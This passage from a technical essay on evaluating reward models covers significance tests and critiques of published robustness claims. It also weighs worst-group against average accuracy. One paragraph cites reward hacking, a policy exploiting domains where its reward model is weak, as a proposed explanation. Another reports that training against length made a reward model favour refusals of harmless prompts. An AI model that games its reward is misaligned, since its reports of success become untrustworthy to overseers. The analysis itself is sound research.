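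where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_m$ is the model's advantage, $\delta_i$ is how easy the question is for every model, and $\gamma_{i,m}$ is the remaining noise. The test, a repeated-measures analysis of variance, compares the variation between models with this remaining noise. With two models it is equivalent to a paired t-test. If it finds a difference, the next step is to test individual pairs of models with a correction for their number.

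In his simulation of four equally good models answering 400 shared questions, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19.2% of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%, and the overall test gave a false alarm 5.2% of the time. He also compared six real language models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant before correction and three after.

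In his first analysis, Mandujano Reyes made a mistake that others could easily repeat. He told the software which subject each question belonged to but not which answers were to the same question. The standard error of a difference between models was then 1.57 points. Adding the missing information reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from ordinary paired tests.

Chandrahas's software compares every pair of models, optionally within each group, and corrects for all the comparisons at once. He applied it to nine language models on a test with 14,042 questions and found that three of the eight accuracy gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. He had only the overall accuracies, so he couldn't use paired tests, which might have distinguished more of the models.

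Groups are much smaller than whole benchmarks, so model rankings within them are less certain. On the 160 instruction-following prompts of RewardBench 2, unpaired tests corrected for all 210 comparisons do not find a significant difference between the leading Skywork model and at least seven others, including some that scored 17 points lower. If the claim could be about any of the five domains scored by accuracy, the correction must cover 1,050 comparisons.

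### Published claims of robustness

Papers on training methods meant to make reward models more robust often highlight the groups with the largest gains. Mandal and colleagues train for robustness to shifts in the data. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) presents PRISM, which discourages rewards that depend on features such as length or flattery. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents CROME, which trains on responses rewritten by a language model. The table compares these papers with Lail and Markham's study, which tests prompted judges and trains no reward model.

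| Study | Groups | Training runs | Error bars | Emphasised result | Fixed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | RewardBench: 4 sections (358–1,431 pairs), 7 Reasoning subsets (164–447) | 5 for sections with Gemma, 1 for subsets | standard errors for the 5-run results | Reasoning and some of its subsets | no |
| Ye and colleagues | RewardBench sections; RM-Bench domains and difficulty levels | one score per model | none in the accuracy tables | Chat Hard, Safety, Reasoning; RM-Bench average | not stated |
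| Srivastava and colleagues | RewardBench sections; RewardBench 2 domains (102–495 prompts) | one score per model in the main tables | run-to-run variance in the appendix | Safety and Reasoning | not stated |
| Lail and Markham | 5 RewardBench 2 domains (159–495 prompts) | none | bootstrap intervals | overall accuracy | judging criteria fixed |

**Distributionally robust RLHF.** Mandal and colleagues use a form of distributionally robust optimisation that needs no named groups. It gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss in each training batch. A parameter $\rho$ sets how much of the total weight can move. They compare six values of $\rho$ on RewardBench and say 0.2 is the best, so they chose the setting on the same benchmark they use to report results.

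At $\rho = 0.2$, mean accuracy on Reasoning over five runs rose from 66.8% to 71.4%. A t-test that treats the runs as independent gives a p-value of about 0.09, before correcting for the four sections and six settings. Chat Hard, the lowest section, fell from 45.0% to 42.5%, with a p-value of about 0.01. The evidence that the method lowered accuracy on Chat Hard is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raised accuracy on Reasoning. None of the six settings raised the lowest of the four section accuracies, either with Gemma-2B or in single runs with the larger Mistral-7B.

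The Reasoning subsets were examined after the gain in that section was known. The paper reports gains of 23.4 points on a set of maths solutions and of 3.1, 2.4 and 5.5 points on C++, JavaScript and Python code. Each figure comes from a single run at the best of the six settings for that subset ($\rho = 0.4$ for maths, 0.8 for C++ and JavaScript, and 0.6 for Python), so no one model achieved all four gains. On the other three code subsets, no setting beat standard training.

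Each code subset has 164 pairs and a standard error of about 3 points, so the best of six settings could easily show such gains by chance. The maths gain is too large to be sampling error from the 447 test pairs, but results vary a great deal between training runs. That run's subset scores work out to about 77% on Reasoning overall, whereas the paper's five-run mean for the same setting is 52.1%, well below standard training. The authors write that they don't know why their method should help with reasoning.

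Ye and colleagues describe clear improvements from PRISM on Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. On Chat Hard, the lowest-scoring section, PRISM scored 68.3% and the strongest competing method with a model of the same size scored 67.8%, a difference of about two of the 456 pairs. An ordinary reward model from the project that supplied PRISM's training data scored 65.1%. Comparing PRISM with that model is a fairer test of the methods, but the gap of about 15 pairs is roughly one unpaired standard error.

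PRISM had the highest average on RM-Bench of the 13 models in the paper, 71.0%. But it scored only 46.9% on the hard comparisons, where the worse response has the more elaborate style. Five other models did better on these, the best being URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B at 53.0%. PRISM scored 90.6% on the easy comparisons, where the styles are reversed, so it still seems biased towards elaborate answers. The paper reports almost no correlation between PRISM's scores and response length. Both results can be true, because a model may give the longer of two answers to the same question a higher score even if length and score are unrelated across different questions.

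**CROME.** Srivastava and colleagues use a language model to identify the qualities that matter for each prompt and to rewrite responses so that they are better or worse in one of those qualities. They also train the reward model to give equal scores to responses paired with unrelated questions. The abstract reports gains of up to 12.4 points on RewardBench's Safety section and 7.1 on Reasoning, compared with RRM, an earlier robust training method. The Safety gain is about six unpaired standard errors, too large to be due to chance in the choice of test pairs.

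Those figures are for models that take two responses and choose between them. For models that score each response separately, as most reward models do, Safety rose by 10.9 points, but the lowest section, Chat Hard, fell from 69.2% to 65.8%. The paper's results on RewardBench 2 show another such conflict.

| Domain | Prompts | RRM | CROME | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 55.8% | 65.3% | +9.5 |
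| Safety | 450 | 57.3% | 66.7% | +9.3 |
| Focus | 495 | 75.2% | 73.9% | −1.2 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 66.1% | 61.7% | −4.4 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 37.5% | 31.9% | −5.6 |

The largest gain is 9.5 points, but worst-group accuracy falls by 5.6. That drop is only nine prompts, and McNemar's test would find it significant only if there were at most 17 prompts that one model got right and the other got wrong.

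RewardBench 2 is also a fresh test of the groups highlighted on the first benchmark. Safety improved again, by almost three unpaired standard errors, so the earlier claim about Safety is well supported. Mathematics, the closest match to Reasoning, did not improve.

The paper also tested 23 ways of altering prompts and responses that should not change which response is better. CROME improved accuracy on 21 of them, and by 9.1% on average, but accuracy fell by 31.1% when the alteration added code.

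To avoid choosing a favourable result, Lail and Markham wrote a one-sentence judging criterion for each RewardBench 2 domain and saved them all to their code repository before collecting any data. They computed confidence intervals by resampling the prompts 2,000 times and compared methods on the same resamples.

Adding the criteria raised one judge's overall accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7%. On precise instruction following, accuracy fell from 34.0% to 32.1%, a difference of three prompts out of 159, which the researchers described as noise. Adding the criteria and averaging eight scores per response raised accuracy on these prompts to 48.8%. Part of that gain probably came from breaking ties, because the judge gives whole-number scores and a tie for first place counts as an error. With one score per response and no added criteria, 20.4% of all prompts ended in a tie, compared with 3.2% when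 the judge had the criteria and eight scores were averaged.

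## Weighing worst-group accuracy against average accuracy

A new training method can raise a reward model's average accuracy while lowering its worst-group accuracy. CROME, for example, averaged 1.5 points higher than an older method across five domains of RewardBench 2, but scored 5.6 points lower on its worst domain. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how the average weights the groups and on what the reward model is for.

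### When the two conflict

Anything that raises accuracy in every group raises both worst-group and average accuracy. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores higher than its predecessor of the same size in all six domains of RewardBench 2. Its average is 84.1, up from 73.1, and its lowest domain score is 66.3%, up from 42.5%. Its developers had collected 26 million curated preference pairs.

A conflict arises when raising accuracy in one group lowers it in another. Sometimes the current data or method causes the conflict, and better data would remove it. But when two populations want different things, more data won't remove the conflict for a reward model that has no information about whose preferences it is predicting.

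Suppose 90% of users belong to one population and 10% to another, and the two disagree on 30% of pairs. A model that always sides with the majority on disputed pairs, and makes no other mistakes, has an accuracy of 100% for the majority and 70% for the minority. A model that sides with each population on half of the disputed pairs has an accuracy of 85% for both. The second model's minimum is 15 points higher, but its average weighted by users is much lower, at 85% instead of 97%. If the two populations count equally, both models average 85%, so raising the minimum doesn't lower the average.

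### How the weights set the price

The same thing happens with topics. Suppose a developer takes the reward model from the invented example in the first section and adds law data to its training set, and accuracy on each of the other groups falls by two points.

| | Pairs | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 400 | 93% | 91% |
| Coding | 300 | 92% | 90% |
| Safety | 250 | 90% | 88% |
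| Law | 50 | 48% | 68% |
| Average over pairs | | 89.7% | 88.8% |
| Average over groups | | 80.8% | 84.3% |

The developer could truthfully report that the average fell by 0.9 points or that it rose by 3.5. If a group gains $G$ points and every other group loses $L$, the weighted average rises whenever the group's weight is above

$$\frac{L}{L+G} .$$

Here that is 2/22, or about 9%. Law makes up 5% of the test pairs, but a legal publisher might get half its questions about law. For that publisher, the retrained model is 9 points better on average. If a report gives the accuracy of every group, readers can apply their own weights.

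### Narrowing the gap from the top

Some reports give the gap between the best and worst groups instead of the worst group's accuracy. If the original model's accuracy dropped to 70% on chat, coding and safety, the gap would shrink from 45 points to 22 with no improvement on law.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) give a real, at least partial, example of this in *Patterning in Practice*. They wanted to make a reward model less biased towards long, formatted answers. They estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would change the model's loss on the easy, normal and hard comparisons of RM-Bench. (In hard comparisons, the worse response has the more elaborate style.) They then retrained the model with weights predicted to lower the hard loss and *raise* the easy loss. They also tried a version with fifteen groups, one for each combination of difficulty level and five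 domains. The figures are mean scores over five training runs.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-group version | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-group version | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The three-group version narrowed the accuracy gap between easy and hard comparisons from 45.2 points to 17.0. Half of that reduction came from higher accuracy on hard comparisons and half from lower accuracy on easy ones. The average hardly changed because RM-Bench weights the difficulty levels equally. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that the longer response is chosen in 56–63% of pairs in open preference datasets. With 60% easy comparisons, 40% hard ones and no normal ones, the average would have fallen by 2.7 points.

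The fifteen-group version raised the average on RM-Bench by 1.7 points but lowered it on RewardBench 2 by 4.3. The gains on RM-Bench are probably larger than a user would see on other data, because Wang and colleagues calculated the training weights from that benchmark's comparisons. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings.

The gain in minimum accuracy also depends on which groups are used to measure it. With the three-group version, the minimum rose by 14.2 points across the three difficulty levels and by 8.0 points across the fifteen combinations of domain and difficulty. It rose by only 0.4 points across whole domains, because code was the worst domain and the method barely affected it.

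One combination got much worse. Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response to these prompts is a full answer, and the wrong one is a refusal, which is usually shorter, so training against length favored refusals. The researchers traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and confirmed this with another experiment.

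SteerRM, another debiasing method, needs no retraining because it suppresses features inside the finished model that respond to Markdown formatting. In the best result from its main set-up, hard accuracy rose by 10.3 points, easy accuracy fell by 5.5 and the average rose by 1.6. That was on a different reward model, so the figures don't show which method is better.

### Rank changes on RewardBench 2

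Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results show how much a model's rank can depend on how its scores are summarized. Their headline score is the unweighted mean of the six domain scores. The table also gives a mean calculated from the same scores but weighted by the number of prompts in each domain. Ranks are out of 21 models.

| Model | Mean over domains | Mean over prompts | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
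| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 (1st) | 88.7 (1st) | 66.3 (1st) |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 82.1 (2nd) | 86.7 (2nd) | 54.4 (joint 4th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 (5th) | 80.4 (14th) | 61.9 (2nd) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7 (7th) | 79.1 (20th) | 57.5 (3rd) |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 (8th) | 83.0 (6th) | 37.2 (20th) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 (14th) | 80.6 (13th) | 54.4 (joint 4th) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks fifth by the published average and second by lowest domain score, but only fourteenth if every prompt counts equally. Focus, factuality and safety contain 76% of the prompts, and Gemini scores lower on focus and factuality than most of its rivals. Changing the weights of the average changes its rank more than switching from the average to the minimum does.

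Precise instruction following is always the lowest domain, so the last column ranks models on 160 prompts. Gemini's score there has a standard error of 3.8 points, compared with about 1.1 for its average. A developer whose product doesn't need to handle constraints such as avoiding the letter u could reasonably ignore that column.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later results show that precise instruction following isn't always the weakest domain. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports results for eight small reward models based on Qwen3. All eight scored lowest on ties, which doesn't count towards the minimum. Among the domains that do count, one model did worst on focus, with an accuracy of 16.4%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

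### Does the low end predict training results?

The main empirical argument for the minimum comes from Frick and colleagues, who trained language models with nine reward models and had people compare the results. The experiment had five steps:

1. They collected 8,000 prompts: 7,000 from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and 500 each from a general knowledge test and a maths test.
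2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each prompt.
3. Each reward model scored the responses. The highest-scoring one became the chosen response, and one at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected response. The drawn ranks were the same for every reward model.
4. They trained a copy of Llama on each of the nine resulting datasets with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without reinforcement learning.
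5. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the nine trained models and three untrained ones without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes, which Frick and colleagues converted into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model.

The table shows the ratings with their 95% intervals. The last two columns, also from the paper, give each reward model's mean and lowest accuracy on five tests with checkable answers.

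| Reward model | Rating of the trained model | Mean accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 (1206–1226) | 69% | 59% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 (1199–1219) | 62% | 55% |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 (1194–1212) | 60% | 44% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 (1191–1209) | 64% | 55% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 (1181–1198) | 61% | 54% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1176 (1166–1185) | 61% | 52% |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 56% | 53% |
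| InternLM2-20B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 63% | 57% |
| Nemotron-340B | 1172 (1163–1180) | 61% | 49% |

Llama without this training had a rating of 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no visible improvement.

Frick and colleagues then tested which summary of a reward model's scores best predicted these ratings. They compared quantiles, from 0 (the lowest score) to 1 (the highest), of each model's standardised scores in six categories of their human preference data, such as hard prompts, coding and maths. Lower quantiles correlated better with the ratings for nearly every metric. For accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80 at a low quantile.

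Nine reward models are too few to establish this. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.80 among nine observations runs from 0.29 to 0.96. The paper's conclusion gives the benchmark's overall correlation with the ratings as 0.77, only 0.03 lower. Even if the two summaries were correlated at 0.95, that difference would be about 0.4 standard errors. The peak is also the best result from several quantiles, which tends to inflate it. More votes would not help much, because the ratings' standard errors of about 5 points are already small compared with their standard deviation of 17.

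The pattern reverses on the five tests with checkable answers, where the ratings correlate more strongly with mean accuracy (about 0.6, calculated from the table) than with the lowest accuracy (about 0.2). Standardising the scores first, as Frick and colleagues did for the human preference data, gives about 0.55 and 0.3. This reversal could also be due to chance. The clearest exception is InternLM2-7B, which had below-chance accuracy on coding but produced the third-best language model. Most of the training prompts came from Chatbot Arena, so a weakness in coding may not have mattered much.

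The proposed explanation also fits the experiment poorly. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a post about the same work, attributes the result to reward hacking, in which a language model in training exploits any domain where the reward model is weak. But the responses here all came from the original Llama before training began. Picking the best of 16 can favour a response that the reward model overrates, but the language model could not search for more such responses during training. If the explanation is right, accuracy in the weakest domains should matter more in reinforcement learning, where the language model keeps writing new responses. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that other training methods may need different qualities in a reward model.

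Later studies have tested how well accuracy predicts training results, but they don't settle whether the low end predicts better than the mean:

- Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven tests. The correlation between average RewardBench 2 score and average result was 0.87. The strongest domain correlation was for factuality, not for precise instruction following, where top models have their lowest scores. They also trained language models with 17 reward models using PPO. Scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results, provided the reward model and the policy came from the same base model and similar training prompts.
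- Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between RM-Bench accuracy and the quality of policies trained with PPO. They used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code. The p-value fits twelve data points, but these came from only four reward models, so they are not independent.
- Ma and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results for their benchmark of personal preferences. The values fit rankings of six models, for which even 0.8 would not be significant.
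- *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning. On one benchmark, their accuracy ranged only from 73% to 76% and had a correlation of 0.37 with training results. A stricter score that also checks the reasoning reached 0.95.

The low-quantile result is therefore a reasonable hypothesis. Testing it would take several dozen reward models and a quantile chosen in advance.

### Trade-offs in robust and pluralistic training

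Specialised training can severely reduce accuracy on one group while improving it on all the others. *VERA* (2026) presents a method for periodically adapting AI judges. The judges were trained on general judgments and chatbot comparisons, with no specific safety objective. On RewardBench 2, the adapted judges improved in the five other domains, but accuracy on safety fell from 81.4% to 50.4% for an 8-billion-parameter judge and from 81.1% to 57.3% for a 14-billion-parameter one. For the smaller judge, a mean gain of just over 6 points in the other domains would raise the plain average despite the 31-point loss on safety.

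Training for robustness to wrong labels has a smaller cost. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, train on rankings of four responses. Their loss mixes the ordinary loss on the recorded ranking $s$ with the loss on the worst possible ranking:

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(s) + \rho\,\max_{s'}\,\ell(s') .$$

The worst ranking is the model's own ranking in reverse, so the extra term takes little compute. They measured agreement with clean test rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, pairwise accuracy is $(1+\tau)/2$. The table gives this accuracy for Qwen3-8B.

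| Training labels | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.05$ | $\rho = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.1% | 67.4% | 67.0% |
| Wrong response always ranked first | 55.2% | 57.3% | 53.8% |

At $\rho = 0.05$, the method loses about 0.8 points if the labels are clean and gains about 2.2 if they are badly corrupted. It would be a net gain on average if the chance of such corruption were above roughly 26%. Doubling $\rho$ made both results worse, so more protection against the worst case doesn't always improve it. The differences are small, and the results table has no error bars.

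When the groups are people, a developer can train a policy on the average of the groups' rewards or on the lowest one. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) compared both with an adaptive method that gives more weight to groups with low rewards in recent training. A group whose recent average reward is 0.1 lower than another's, on a scale from 0 to 1, gets about 2.7 times the other group's weight. In one task, the language model ranked the answers to survey questions, and the score measured how closely its ranking matched each group's. Each cell gives the mean score over groups, then the minimum, out of 100.

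| Survey and language model | Trained on the average | Trained on the minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 46.9 / 35.9 | 47.5 / 42.0 | 51.1 / 46.1 |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 52.6 / 41.7 | 45.1 / 43.1 | 53.6 / 48.7 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 41.6 / 35.3 | 42.2 / 40.9 | 44.2 / 42.9 |
| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 51.8 / 30.9 | 50.0 / 31.2 | 50.3 / 31.5 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 47.5 / 27.0 | 43.4 / 29.4 | 49.9 / 28.5 |
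| US groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 42.4 / 21.0 | 42.8 / 23.7 | 45.0 / 23.0 |

Training on the minimum raised the minimum in all six cases compared with training on the mean, but it lowered the mean in three of them. With Llama on the country survey, the minimum rose by 1.4 points while the mean fell by 7.5. In all three country cases, the adaptive method produced a higher minimum and a higher mean than either alternative, so the apparent conflict there came partly from the training method.

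In a second task, predicting how many people in each country would choose each answer, Gemma and Llama had a slightly lower minimum score when trained on the minimum than when trained on the average. These are scores for language models, not preference accuracies of reward models, and Srewa and colleagues report them without error bars. The preferences came from a model that predicts each group's answers, so the scores could miss differences between groups that this model failed to learn.

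### Summaries between the minimum and the mean

Several single-number summaries lie between the two extremes. Srewa and colleagues describe a family from earlier work by Park and colleagues. Applied to $K$ group accuracies, it is

$$M_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_g e^{\alpha \hat{A}_g}\right) .$$

This summary approaches the average over groups as $\alpha$ approaches 0, and the minimum as $\alpha$ goes to $-\infty$. The table shows it and some simpler summaries for the invented model before and after the extra law training.

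| Summary | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Average over pairs | 89.7% | 88.8% |
| Average over groups | 80.8% | 84.3% |
| $M_\alpha$ with $\alpha = -1$ | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| $M_\alpha$ with $\alpha = -10$ | 61.5% | 78.9% |
| Second-lowest group | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| Mean of the two lowest groups | 69.0% | 78.0% |
| Minimum | 48.0% | 68.0% |

The second-lowest group accuracy is a low quantile, and it favours the original model because it does not depend on accuracy in the worst group. If accuracy on law fell to zero, the second-lowest accuracy would still be 90%. A low quantile is useful when there are many groups and the lowest score may reflect bad labels, but it is risky with four or six groups that all matter.

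The mean of the lowest few groups doesn't have this blind spot, and it is easier to explain than $M_\alpha$, whose $\alpha$ has no obvious practical meaning. It is also more stable than the minimum, but still biased downwards. The number of groups has to be fixed in advance. When groups differ greatly in size, averaging over the worst 10% or 20% of the data is better, because splitting a group into two equally accurate parts then doesn't change the result.

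A plot of the average against the minimum, with an interval for each, shows the trade-off that a single number can't. A model is worth considering if no other model beats it on both. On RewardBench 2, only Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B meets that condition, since it leads on both, so choosing from the 21 models involves no trade-off between these two figures. Without it, two candidates would remain. LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B has an average 2.6 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and Gemini's lowest domain score is 7.5 points higher than LMUnit's. Both differences are less than two unpaired standard errors, which readers couldn't see on a plot without intervals.

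A developer who has to pick one model can set a floor for the minimum and choose the highest average among the models that meet it:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_g w_g \hat{A}_g \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_g L_g \ge f ,$$

where $w_g$ is the group's share of expected use, $L_g$ is the lower confidence bound for its accuracy and $f$ is the floor. The bound makes a real difference here. With a floor of 50% on the observed score, both LMUnit and Gemini 2.5 Pro qualify, and LMUnit has the higher average. Their 95% lower bounds are 48% and 55%, so only Gemini meets a floor that applies to the bound.

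The floor has to be based on the needs of the application, because a developer who sets it after seeing the scores can admit or exclude almost any model. A floor also creates a sharp cut-off that the data may not justify. If the floor is 50%, a model with a lower bound of 49.9% fails and one with 50.1% passes, even if the first is far more accurate on every other group.

### Which figure suits which use

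The case for the minimum is strongest when a gain for one group can't make up for a loss to another. If a reward model predicts Nigerian users' preferences poorly, higher accuracy for Canadian users doesn't compensate them. The minimum also suits uses where the mix of prompts or responses may change, including reinforcement learning, although Frick and colleagues' experiment is only weak evidence for using it in reinforcement learning.

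Worst-group accuracy depends on a single group, often a small one, so improvements in other groups don't change it. If a model scores lowest on precise instruction following in RewardBench 2, for example, it could gain 10 points in every other domain and its worst-group accuracy would stay the same. Average accuracy uses all the data and has a smaller standard error. It is also the right measure of expected accuracy when the group weights match actual use. A company that uses a reward model to choose between several drafts of each reply can set the weights this way if it knows what its customers ask about.

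In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Nathan Lambert, one of RewardBench's developers, recommends that users evaluate models on the "dimensions that matter most to them". For a maths tutor, that could mean giving the maths score most of the weight and setting a minimum safety score. A model that filters training data for a general chatbot needs a broader average and a separate check on each population whose responses the filter might remove.

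The PPO results from Malik and colleagues suggest that slightly lower average accuracy may do little harm in reinforcement learning, but the researchers didn't test whether higher worst-group accuracy would have produced better policies.
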